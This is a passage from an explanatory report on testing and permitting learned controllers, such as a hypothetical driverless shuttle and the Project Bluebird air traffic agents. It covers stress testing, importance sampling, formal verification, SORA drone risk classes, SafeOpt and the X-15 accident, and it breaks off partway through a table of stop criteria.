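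Falsification can also return failures that would almost never happen. The lowest margin might come from a pedestrian who sprints out from behind a van at eight metres a second. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely path to a failure instead. It divides a run into time steps, and at each step a second learning program, the adversary, picks a small disturbance, such as a change in someone's walking pace or a lost camera frame. Engineers supply a probability p for each disturbance. If the disturbances are independent, the adversary's task over T steps is to

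maximise p(w₁) × p(w₂) × … × p(w_T), subject to m < 0.

The adversary's reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, which turns the product of the probabilities into a sum. If the run ends safely, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the remaining margin. Suppose the engineers give the sprinting pedestrian a probability of one in a billion. The bus might also hit someone after five small mishaps in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. That path has a probability of one in 100,000, so it is 10,000 times as likely as the sprint and much more useful to know about.

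Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They used it to find simulated near-collisions involving ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The method finds individual paths to failure but does not give the total probability of failure, and many unlikely paths can together add up to more risk than the most likely one.

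### Estimating how often failures would happen

The obvious way to estimate that total is to draw conditions at random, as often as they occur in the world, and count the failures. If the true failure probability is P and the engineers make N independent runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by P) is

√((1 − P) / (N × P)), which is about 1/√(N × P) when P is small.

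Estimating the controller's failure rate with a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If the controller fails in 1 run in 100,000, observing that many takes about 10 million runs. At one minute per run, one computer would need 19 years.

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by running dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(w) be the probability of conditions w in the world and q(w) their probability in the simulated sample. The estimate is

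P̂ = (1/N) × Σ 1[m(wᵢ) < 0] × p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ), with each wᵢ drawn from q.

The bracketed term is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The weight p/q makes a failure count for less if the engineers oversampled its conditions.

Suppose the sun is low on 1 shuttle trip in 1,000, and the bus fails on 1 in 100 of those trips and never otherwise. The overall failure probability is then 1 in 100,000. If the engineers make 20,000 runs and put a low sun in half of them, they should see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted total of 0.2, divided by 20,000 runs, again gives 1 in 100,000. The relative error is about 10 per cent, which would take 500 times as many runs to achieve if the low sun appeared only at its natural rate.

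But the engineers had to know that low sun was dangerous. Suppose the bus also fails on 1 ordinary trip in 100,000, when someone carries a large box across the road, and that this doubles the true risk. With only 10,000 ordinary runs in the sample, there is a 90 per cent chance that this failure never appears. The engineers would then report half the true risk, with a small apparent error. The weights also depend on p, which can be hard to estimate. An almanac gives the height of the sun, but nobody has good figures for how often people step in front of a driverless bus to see whether it will stop.

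### What a mathematical proof can cover

All these methods test individual runs. In formal verification, engineers try to prove that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the shuttle, X might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most 1 per cent in the brightness of each pixel, and Y might be all steering commands within two degrees of the command for that photograph.

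Many verifiers work by passing ranges of numbers through the network, layer by layer. These ranges can be wider than the true ones. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, a − a is always 0, but a simple verifier that treats the two terms separately gives a range of −1 to 1. A better verifier tracks some of the relationships between terms. If it still cannot prove the statement, it splits the problem into cases and checks each one. The number of cases can double with every neuron it splits, so large networks are difficult to verify.

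*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a round of an annual competition with eight teams and 25 sets of problems. Over the years, the competition's problems have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The classifier's problems concern very small changes to single images, whereas a low sun changes most of the picture, so they do not show that verifiers can prove broad claims about networks of that size.

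A controller is harder to verify than a classifier, because the proof must account for how the controller's actions affect the machine and therefore its own later inputs. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) verified controllers for several simulated systems with known equations. They trained each controller together with a mathematical certificate of stability, and their verifier was up to 10,000 times faster than an older type of solver. The method provides some of what classical control theory offers. However, it works only where engineers can write down the machine's equations and the controller reads the machine's state directly, so it does not apply to the shuttle, which drives by camera. The University of York guidance lists assumptions about the environment as a difficulty for every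 verification approach, partly because those assumptions need verifying too.

A proof can also fail to apply to the installed software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can prove a claim that holds for a network in exact arithmetic but is false for the deployed network, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. An authority should therefore ask which property the developers proved, over which inputs and on what hardware.

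### From the simulator to the machine

Controllers trained in simulation have sometimes worked on real machines at the first attempt. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case. A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. The researchers trained a neural network in a simulator and then ran it, without further training, on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the network at a set time. The network then adjusted the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and at one point kept two separate plasmas in the chamber.

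The researchers knew that their simulator modelled some conditions badly, so they trained the controller to avoid them. Physicists also have good equations for how the coils affect the plasma, and a failure would end the experiment and perhaps strain the machine, but nobody is inside it. The shuttle has no comparably good equations, and people could be inside it when it fails.

Later work improved the method and applied it to other machines. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reported up to 65 per cent better accuracy in the plasma's shape in simulation and supported the results with new experiments on TCV. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) described a controller for the American DIII-D tokamak, trained on a model learned from past experiments.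 The controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid an instability that the model could forecast up to 300 milliseconds ahead. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work on simulation and learned control for SPARC, a tokamak then under construction.

A simulator can be wrong about the machine, the sensors, the timing or the people nearby. If it shows a failure that could not happen, engineers waste time checking it. If it misses a real failure, the problem is much worse, because nothing in the results draws attention to it. Training in the simulator adds to the problem, since a controller can learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes.

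### Testing the simulator

Project Bluebird is an example of testing a simulator against the real world. It is a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter that builds software agents for air traffic control. The agents give aircraft the instructions a human controller would, such as to turn or climb. According to the University of Exeter, the project originally aimed to produce the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials.

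The project's simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy that takes in data from the real system. It covers the high-altitude airspace of the London Area Control Centre and draws on more than 20 million recorded flights. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, compared its simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s with real descents that they had kept out of the model's training data. They compared both the averages and the full distributions of descent times. At the point where the two distributions differed most, the shares of aircraft that had finished descending were about 16 percentage points apart.

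They also replayed a week of traffic from July 2019, using the model's single most likely path for each aircraft. The model's predicted rate of descent was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, against 1,009 for the industry's standard model. That is a large improvement, but an error of that size, if it lasted, would add up to 1,000 feet, the required vertical gap, in less than two minutes. This is a good reason to test agents on a range of possible paths, which the twin can also generate.

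For an artificial sector that NATS uses in training, the researchers compared the twin with a different standard, the simulator at NATS's college. They gave the twin the instructions that trainees had given there and measured how far its aircraft deviated from those in the college's simulator. Instructors suggested tolerances of 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically, half the minimum separation in each direction. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92 to 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within these limits in the three exercises used as an examination. Staff checked the remaining aircraft by hand for conflicts that the errors might have created or removed.

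An authority could ask for the same kinds of evidence about the shuttle's simulator, but it would also have to decide how much error is acceptable. Pepper and colleagues admit that their statistical distances are difficult to interpret, and they mention thresholds set by a regulator only as a future possibility. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out what evidence the twin needs, but they do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses.

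Human controllers gave all the instructions in the replays, so the tests show only that the twin is accurate when someone controls traffic as people do. An agent might give combinations of instructions that no person would, and take the simulated aircraft into conditions that the researchers never compared with reality. Someone also has to set up emergencies such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand, so a search that varies only traffic and weather will never encounter one.

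For the shuttle, the authority could ask the operator to submit the simulated braking distance on a wet track, or the simulated camera image at the sunny bend, before anyone recorded the real one. This would make it harder to adjust the simulator to match a known answer. Comparisons are most useful where the search found the lowest margins.

### Project Bluebird's examination

Bluebird's researchers wanted a better measure of an agent than a count of simulated near-misses, so they adapted an examination for human trainees. New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents could practise on copies of these exercises as often as their developers liked, but the developers kept the examination exercises hidden from the agents.

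In the examination, an agent controls traffic in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches and grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor then reviews the reports and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent passes only if all four are satisfactory. The examination leaves out radio communication and human factors, such as how a trainee responds to mistakes.

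Such grades are of little use if they depend on who gives them, so Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors agreed on the ranking far more than chance would produce, but not perfectly, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They were about as consistent in grading the agents as in grading the trainees.

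The researchers examined two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to plan the paths of all the aircraft together. Neither is a learned controller, so the results show how the examination works but not how a learned agent would perform.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
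| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent passed. CANSO, the air navigation industry's association, quotes the project as blaming one agent's problems on a lack of processing power rather than on its method. That kind of fault may not appear in a simulator that waits for the agent to finish calculating. Hawk's developers revised it after the first round, partly in response to the examiners' comments. An authority reviewing the second result would want to know whether the agent was tested on new exercises.

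In the assessors' reports, no two aircraft came closer than the minimum separation, so an automatic test that checked only actual distances would have passed both agents on safety. But trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, whatever the wind does and however slowly a pilot responds. The assessor found six cases where Hawk had not ensured separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

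If engineers define the margin m as the smallest distance between aircraft during a run, a controller can score well by luck. They could instead pause the run at each step, simulate what would happen if the controller gave no further instructions, including with unfavourable winds and slow pilots, and record the smallest distance in that simulation. A search using the second definition would find Hawk's errors even if none of them led to a near-collision.

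*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports that working controllers also watched Hawk and Falcon in simulation and often judged them to fall short of good controlling. For example, they thought Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots. The best of the current agents has failed an examination from the first stage of a controller's training, so Pepper and colleagues seem generous in describing the agents as close to human performance in routine scenarios.

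Even if the controller passed the examination, it would have been tested on only 90 minutes of traffic. Examiners can infer a lot from 90 minutes with a human trainee, because a person who understands three crossing conflicts will probably understand a fourth. That inference is much weaker for a learned controller. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 10 million half-hour exercises would take one computer about 11 years, or a hundred computers about six weeks. Such a run could count rare failures, but an instructor could not watch it, so an authority would want both the run and the examination.

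### Shadow mode and its blind spot

In *shadow mode*, the controller receives live inputs and its outputs are recorded but not acted on. A person could drive the shuttle while the controller computed its own steering and braking commands. The controller would encounter glare, dirty lenses and missing data as often as they occur on the route, but could not hurt anyone.

In shadow mode, the controller's steering has no effect on the bus. If it steers slightly towards the kerb, the bus stays on the driver's path, and the next camera image is taken from there. Small errors that would build on one another in real operation therefore never accumulate. Shadow mode measures the controller's errors only along a good driver's path, which is close to what its training already measured. Pedestrians are also reacting to a bus with a person at the wheel.

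Shadow mode results can be hard to interpret. When the controller would have braked and the driver did not, either may have been right, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had braked. Shadow mode also encounters dangerous conditions only as often as they naturally occur, so it finds rare failures as slowly as plain sampling does.

Bluebird planned a version that deals with part of the problem. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a trial planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive live traffic data through a one-way link and send its instructions to digital aircraft in the twin. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the human controllers on duty. NATS's research lead, Richard Cannon, told IBTimes UK that the agent would have no authority over real aircraft.

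This agent would have to deal with the results of its own instructions, but the twin would compute those results. After a few minutes its traffic would differ from the real traffic, and the trial would become a simulation that started from live data. In the twin, aircraft outside the agent's sector follow their recorded or live paths. If the agent delivered an aircraft late to the next sector, the replayed aircraft there could not move out of its way, whereas a human controller managing both the late aircraft and the others might move them.

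It is unclear whether the live shadow trial has taken place. Earlier trials used historical traffic, with an agent controlling a sector over London while human controllers handled the one above it. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the live trial as an aim and wrote that the twin's ability to take live data was under development. Pepper and colleagues, however, described a live feed as available that month. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page does not mention a live trial, and Procter and colleagues' later work took place in simulation. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, still do not specify in detail how agents might eventually work alongside controllers.

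The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical supervised trial with live traffic, using a learned agent that has passed the examination. The agent recommends instructions to a human controller, who may accept, change or reject them. This would go beyond shadow mode, because the controller could act on a recommendation and so move real aircraft. The case study calls the trial a plausible near-future scenario and places the real agent in simulation-based research. The published examination results cover only Hawk and Falcon, so the learned agent's pass is best read as part of the scenario.

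The agent would be a good candidate for formal verification. Its network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which makes it smaller than the collision-avoidance networks that verification tools have handled for years. Its developers could plausibly prove, for example, that it never recommends a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. Proving that it keeps all aircraft apart for half an hour would be far harder, because the proof would have to account for the wind, the pilots and every later instruction.

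### When a search finds no failure

If the shuttle's operator reports that a month-long search found no failures, the authority should first find out how the test conditions were chosen. If the operator drew them at random, the result supports a statistical limit on the failure rate in the simulator, much as failure-free trips on a real road support one for that road. If an optimisation algorithm chose them, the search probably covered more dangerous conditions, but the number of runs cannot be converted into a failure rate. Unlike a completed proof, neither kind of search covers every case in its set, and the result applies only to the version of the controller tested and the ranges that the engineers chose.

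The authority can also test the search by asking the operator to plant known faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the search finds. For example, a copy might ignore pedestrians at a single bend when the sun is between 10 and 12 degrees high. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to formal verifiers. Its problems contain hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in established verifiers that had reported false statements as proved. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the score probably overstates the share of natural faults the search would find.

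A search that finds nothing is much less reassuring if the simulator might not reproduce the cause of a fault. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the authority thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the controller has a serious fault somewhere in dry daylight, and that the search finds 90 per cent of planted faults. If the simulator reproduces everything relevant, finding nothing reduces the chance of a serious fault to about 9 per cent. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that the simulator reproduces the fault's cause, the search would detect the fault, if it exists, 54 per cent of the time. Finding nothing would then reduce the chance of a serious fault only to about 32 per cent.

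The shuttle has such a hole at the bend where low sun shines into the camera. If the simulator draws the sun but not the glare inside the lens, the controller will detect every simulated pedestrian there, and another 10 million runs will not reveal the failure. To check whether the simulator reproduces the glare, the operator would have to compare simulated images with real ones, for instance by having a person drive the shuttle past the bend on sunny evenings with the camera recording.

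## Setting the limits of a trial and widening them

Camera recordings at the sunny bend could show whether the simulator reproduces glare, but a person would still be driving the bus. To learn how the controller behaves among pedestrians, the operator eventually has to let it steer and brake. The authority then has to decide where, how fast, for how long and near how many people the bus may drive, and what would justify relaxing those limits.

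### What a permit can cap

A cap can reduce the harm from an error even if nobody knows what causes the error, which makes caps especially useful for learned controllers. For the shuttle's first trial, the authority might choose these:

| Quantity | First cap for the shuttle | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 km/h | Shortens the stopping distance and gives a safety driver more time |
| Energy | Bus and load weigh at most 3 tonnes together | Makes collisions less severe |
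| Area | The 4 km route, with no detours | Keeps the bus on streets the operator has surveyed |
| Weather | Dry daylight | Keeps the bus closer to its training data |
| Duration | 500 hours of driving | Limits total exposure |
| Number of units | One bus | Prevents a shared fault from appearing in several places at once |
| People nearby | No trips on market days or at the end of the school day | Puts fewer people in the bus's way |

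Limits on speed and energy overlap, because kinetic energy is ½mv². A 3-tonne bus has about 72 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 25 km/h and 12 at 10 km/h. But 20 passengers would add half as much again at either speed, so an energy cap has to limit the load too.

A cap on duration should limit hours of driving as well as months. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) states that the agency's drone authorisations last two years. Operators then need a new decision, but a drone could fly for ten hours in two years or for thousands. The number of units also matters. Ten buses driving 50 hours each cover the same total as one bus driving 500 hours, but if they share a fault, several of them could hit someone before anyone has understood the first collision.

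The learned controller shouldn't enforce the caps, since nobody knows how reliable it is. The shuttle's motor could have a governor that the controller cannot override. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), which an international group of aviation authorities wrote for drones, is similarly strict about speed. It requires applicants to use the highest speed that anyone could command, as the designer defines it, even if the operator plans to fly more slowly. Weather caps are harder to enforce because rain can start halfway along the route, so the permit has to specify what the shuttle does then.

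JARUS also surrounds the permitted area, called the "flight geography", with two zones. A drone normally stays inside the flight geography. If it enters the contingency volume around that area, the crew must treat the situation as abnormal and bring the drone back. The outermost zone is a buffer on the ground, where a drone that is out of control should come down. The shuttle's authority could layer the speed cap in the same way. The controller would aim for at most 10 km/h, an alarm at 11 km/h would send the bus to the next stop, and the governor would cut the motor at 12 km/h.

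### A risk budget

To see how much a set of caps achieves, the authority can estimate the injuries it should expect from the whole trial:

expected injuries = harmful errors per hour × chance that containment fails × chance that a person is in the way × hours

Suppose the shuttle makes 0.1 harmful errors an hour, or one every ten hours. Containment, which here means the safety driver, the emergency brake and anything else that could stop an error from doing harm, fails once in 1,000 errors. A person is in the way 5 per cent of the time, and the trial lasts 500 hours. The expected number of injuries is

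0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 500 = 0.0025.

If 400 towns ran the same trial, we would expect one injury among them. With the same controller but containment that works only 90 per cent of the time, we would expect 0.25 injuries per trial, or one for every four trials.

The error rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because the controller has hardly driven. As in the nuclear regulators' exercise, the authority could assume the worst, such as a harmful error on every trip. At 10 km/h a trip takes 24 minutes, so the controller would make 2.5 harmful errors an hour, and the estimate would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0625. To bring it back down, the authority could shorten the trial to 20 hours, or require a fence or a better emergency brake. When the error rate is unknown, approval therefore has to depend on containment and exposure.

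The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, and often they aren't. Low sun could blind the controller's camera, the emergency brake's camera and the safety driver at the same moment. Suppose half the harmful errors happen in low sun, and containment fails for one in five of those but only one in 1,000 of the rest. Containment then fails for about 10 per cent of all harmful errors, and expected injuries go back up to 0.25.

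The figure for people in the way has a similar problem. If the controller's typical harmful error is to miss a pedestrian, that error can happen only when a pedestrian is there. The chance that a person is in the way is then close to 1 instead of 0.05, which makes the estimate about 20 times as high. The estimate should use how often containment fails given such an error, which an operator that tested its emergency brake only at noon would not know, and how often someone is in the way given both the error and the containment failure.

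### How drone authorities turn people and energy into safeguards

SORA, the risk assessment behind many drone authorisations, is a coarser version of the same budget. JARUS sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground, to match the risk from crewed aviation. The shuttle's 0.0025 injuries in 500 hours equal 5 per million hours. If one injury in ten were fatal, the trial would cause 0.5 deaths per million hours and meet the drone target. With 90 per cent containment, it would cause 50 deaths per million hours, which is 50 times the target.

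The applicant first looks up a ground risk class. It depends on the drone's size and maximum speed, and on the most crowded part of the area where it might come down. These are the classes for the three smaller sizes:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
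| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

Each additional class represents roughly ten times the risk. The population bands and the drone's *critical area*, the patch of ground in which a crash could kill someone, both increase by factors of ten. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which brings this version of SORA into EU practice, gives critical areas of 6.5, 65 and 650 square metres for the three columns. Adding classes is therefore equivalent to multiplying in the risk budget.

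The critical area depends on impact energy. In the standard model in EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the drone glides down at 35 degrees, hits the ground and slides. The slide counts as lethal until friction has reduced the drone's kinetic energy to 290 joules, which a 20 kg drone has at 5.4 metres a second. If that drone is 2.5 metres across and cruises at up to 30 metres a second, the formula gives a critical area of about 38 square metres. Halving the maximum speed reduces the area to about 14 square metres because the slide is much shorter.

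The previous version of SORA used expected kinetic energy directly. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, told applicants to calculate it from cruising speed for fixed-wing drones and from terminal falling speed for rotorcraft. CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, does not accept energy calculations as a reason to move a drone to a different column.

Operators can lower their class by reducing the risk. Flying a drone across a market square only when the square is nearly empty lowers the class by one if it cuts the number of people at risk by 90 per cent, and by two if it cuts the number by 99 per cent. A parachute that makes crashes 90 per cent less deadly also lowers the class by one, as do buildings that shelter most people from a small drone. EASA does not let an operator count night flying twice, once because fewer people are in the street and again because more of them are indoors.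 Those are the same people, so multiplying the two reductions would again wrongly treat them as independent.

EASA is also wary of operators who argue only that their flights are short. An authority may accept that argument in a particular case but should consider the cumulative risk, because ten operators who each fly a tenth as long as a single operator together expose a town to as much danger as that operator would.

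The final class and the risk of meeting crewed aircraft together determine which of six assurance levels applies. The 2.5-metre drone over a suburb would start in class 6 and drop to class 5 because of the buildings. In airspace with little traffic, it would be at level IV, which EASA associates with less than one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. Over fenced ground in reserved airspace, the same drone would be at level I. EASA's limit for level V is ten times stricter than for level IV. If the same factor applied at every level, the limit for level I would be one loss of control every ten flight hours, the rate we assumed for the shuttle.

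A drone that often goes out of control needs something to keep it from flying away, so JARUS also sets containment requirements, which become stricter as the assurance level falls. If the fenced ground lies beside a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre, a 2.5-metre drone needs medium containment at level I or II but only low containment at level III or above. If an outdoor crowd of 100,000 gathers within a kilometre, the requirement rises to high for levels I and II and to medium for level III.

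A safeguard's overall grade is the lower of its grades for performance and proof. In general, an operator only has to declare that a low-grade safeguard works, but has to supply evidence for a medium-grade one, and a competent third party has to verify a high-grade one. If the shuttle's authority used this rule, an excellent emergency brake supported only by the operator's declaration would get a low grade.

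SORA is less convincing on the controller itself. JARUS intends it for all levels of automation, and each assurance level sets requirements for up to 17 safety objectives. These objectives are based on long experience of what has kept drones safe, such as maintenance, a rested crew and a good radio link. None of their titles mentions training data or behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. A learned controller could have thorough documentation for all 17 and still lose control far more often than its assurance level allows. The case for approving it would be much stronger over fenced ground with good containment, where SORA relies least on the drone staying under control.

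SORA also counts only deaths and excludes passengers. A road authority that borrowed the approach would need its own table that includes injuries and uses pedestrians per hundred metres of street instead of people per square kilometre.

### Relaxing the limits step by step

A 20-hour trial at 10 km/h may be safe, but the town presumably wants a bus that can go faster and run in the rain. Flight-test teams have long relaxed limits using what they call the build-up method. They start at a point they understand well, change one condition by a small amount and compare the result with a prediction they wrote down beforehand. If the result matches the prediction, they take another step. Otherwise they stop until they can explain the difference, even if the flight went well.

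For example, in tests for flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing off, the team flies slightly faster each time, gives the wing a small jolt and measures how quickly the shaking dies away. The shaking usually lasts longer as the dangerous speed gets closer, which gives the team some warning. Mickler also describes testing "progressively", but besides small steps, the method needs a prediction that could turn out wrong and something measurable that changes before the failure.

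The shuttle's team would need the same discipline. If it raised the speed and started driving in rain on the same day, it would not know which change had reduced the distance to pedestrians. A result that is better than predicted is also a reason to pause. If the shuttle stops 4 metres from pedestrians when the team expected 2.5, it may be braking for shadows.

Changing one condition at a time does not show how conditions combine. A bus may be safe at 16 km/h on a dry road and at 10 km/h on a wet road, but unsafe at 16 km/h when the road is wet. Each untried combination is therefore a new step in widening the limits.

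#### SafeOpt

In 2015, Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm that automates a similar process. It searches for a machine's best settings and is designed to avoid using unsafe ones during the search. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to tune the controllers of small four-rotor drones.

Let m(x) be the safety margin at setting x, and call the setting safe if m(x) is at least some minimum m₀. SafeOpt then works like this:

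1. Engineers supply a starting set of settings that they already know to be safe. For the quadrotors, this was one set of controller parameters.
2. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the margin at every setting. It gives a best estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with distance from the tested settings. The lower confidence bound is l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), and the upper one is μ(x) + βσ(x), where a larger β makes the algorithm more cautious.
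3. The algorithm adds an untested setting x to the safe set if some setting x′ that is already in the set satisfies l(x′) − L × |x − x′| ≥ m₀. L is the *Lipschitz constant*, a cap on how fast the margin can change from one setting to the next.
4. Among the safe settings, the algorithm picks out those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set if someone tested them. It tests whichever of these it is least certain about, and then returns to step 2.

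Suppose the shuttle has a proven margin of 3 metres at 10 km/h, and the engineers believe that it loses at most L = 0.5 metres for each extra km/h. With m₀ = 0, the rule permits a step of 3/0.5 = 6 km/h, to 16 km/h. If the shuttle in fact loses 1 metre per km/h, it is safe only up to 13 km/h, and its margin at 16 km/h is −3 metres. The algorithm would still class 16 km/h as safe, because it relies on the engineers' guess for L.

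A small step would have shown, at little risk, that L was too low. At 11 km/h, the engineers' assumption implies a margin of at least 2.5 metres, but the team would have measured about 2. The rule gives the longest step that is safe if L is right, whereas a flight tester would take a much shorter one to check L. SafeOpt can easily take long steps instead, because it prefers uncertain settings, which tend to lie near the edge of the safe set.

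Researchers have since made the algorithm more practical. Sui and colleagues returned to it in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which allows several safety constraints at once but still assumes a Lipschitz constant, according to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020). The shuttle could then have one margin for pedestrians and another for how hard it brakes with passengers standing. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) replaces the original's fixed grid of settings with a series of optimisation problems, which helps because a grid grows quickly with each added condition. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) proposes another way to choose the next test.

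All of these methods use Gaussian processes, which also depend on an assumption about how smoothly the margin varies, and choosing tests better does not make that assumption true. The operator also cannot choose every condition the way an engineer chooses a controller setting. It can set the speed to 11 km/h, but not how a child behaves at the kerb.

### When failure comes without warning

Learned controllers are hard to test with the build-up method because they can fail abruptly, as one of the robot-arm controllers did when its camera images became more blurred. Suppose the shuttle stops well short of every pedestrian up to 14 km/h, but at 15 km/h its camera images blur just enough for it to miss people in dark coats. No finite Lipschitz constant describes a jump like that. Halving the step size would not help, because the last safe step would look just like the ones before it.

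The team can look for a measure that declines earlier, such as the distance at which the controller first detects a person. It can also try each new step away from people first. If the bus first drives at 15 km/h on a closed road with soft dummies in dark coats, there is almost no chance that a person is in the way, and if the controller suddenly failed, the bus would hit a dummy. The team would then try only the speeds that pass this stage on the street. But the dummies can reveal the failure only if someone thinks of dressing them in dark coats.

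#### The X-15 accident

The worst failures can come from conditions that nobody was varying. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968 to study flight at very high speeds and altitudes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* notes that only one aircraft in the programme, X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system. This system, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted the strength of its own corrections during flight. Engineers wrote the rule for these adjustments instead of training the system on data, so it was not a learned controller. But like one, it could behave unexpectedly in conditions its developers had not tried.

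On 15 November 1967, the X-15 went out of control at 230,000 feet (about 70 km) while flying near Mach 5. At one point the pilot, Major Michael Adams, was in a good position to recover, at least in theory. But the adaptive system corrected so strongly that the plane began to pitch rapidly up and down, with growing force, as it dived at 160,000 feet a minute. The aircraft broke up, and Adams died. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

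According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the control system had been proven on earlier flights but still contributed to the accident. According to the same article, the accident began with an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread into the aircraft's guidance and control systems.

The original investigators put more weight on the pilot. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that they found technical and aerodynamic problems had increased his workload, and that vertigo contributed to the accident. These accounts can all be true, so it would be wrong to blame adaptive control alone.

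Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later recreated the control problem in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, using a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96. This is encouraging for simulation, but they already knew which flight to reproduce.

The electrical fault is the most troubling part for a build-up programme, because a team can raise speed and height in careful steps and learn nothing about electrical noise from a new payload. Even a minor addition to the shuttle, such as a new advertising screen, could interfere with its camera in the same way. Any change to the vehicle should therefore count as a change of condition, even if the controller is unchanged.

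When a controller adjusts itself, two flights at the same speed and height can have different safety margins if the controller is correcting more strongly on one of them. A margin measured on one day may therefore no longer apply the next. The operator could either switch off these adjustments during the trial or record them and treat each large change as a new step.

### Deciding beforehand when to widen, hold or stop

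In the X-15 accident, Adams's heading had drifted, and he apparently didn't notice. The investigators recommended a heading indicator in the control room, fed by data from the aircraft. A rule to stop if the heading is off by 10 degrees is of little use if nobody on the ground can read the heading. For each criterion in a permit, the operator should state which instrument measures it, who watches that instrument and how quickly that person can act.

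The operator and the authority should agree on the criteria before the first run. Otherwise, if the bus passes someone at 1.1 metres after the operator promised 1.5, the operator will easily find reasons why that pedestrian was unusual. Some of those reasons may be right, but an operator that has already announced an opening date will find it hard to judge them impartially.

The criteria for the step from 10 to 11 km/h might look like this. The operator may widen the limits only if every row allows it, and must stop if any row requires it.

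| Measurement | Widen | Hold | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | At least 2.5 m, as predicted | 1 to 2.5 m | Under 1 m |
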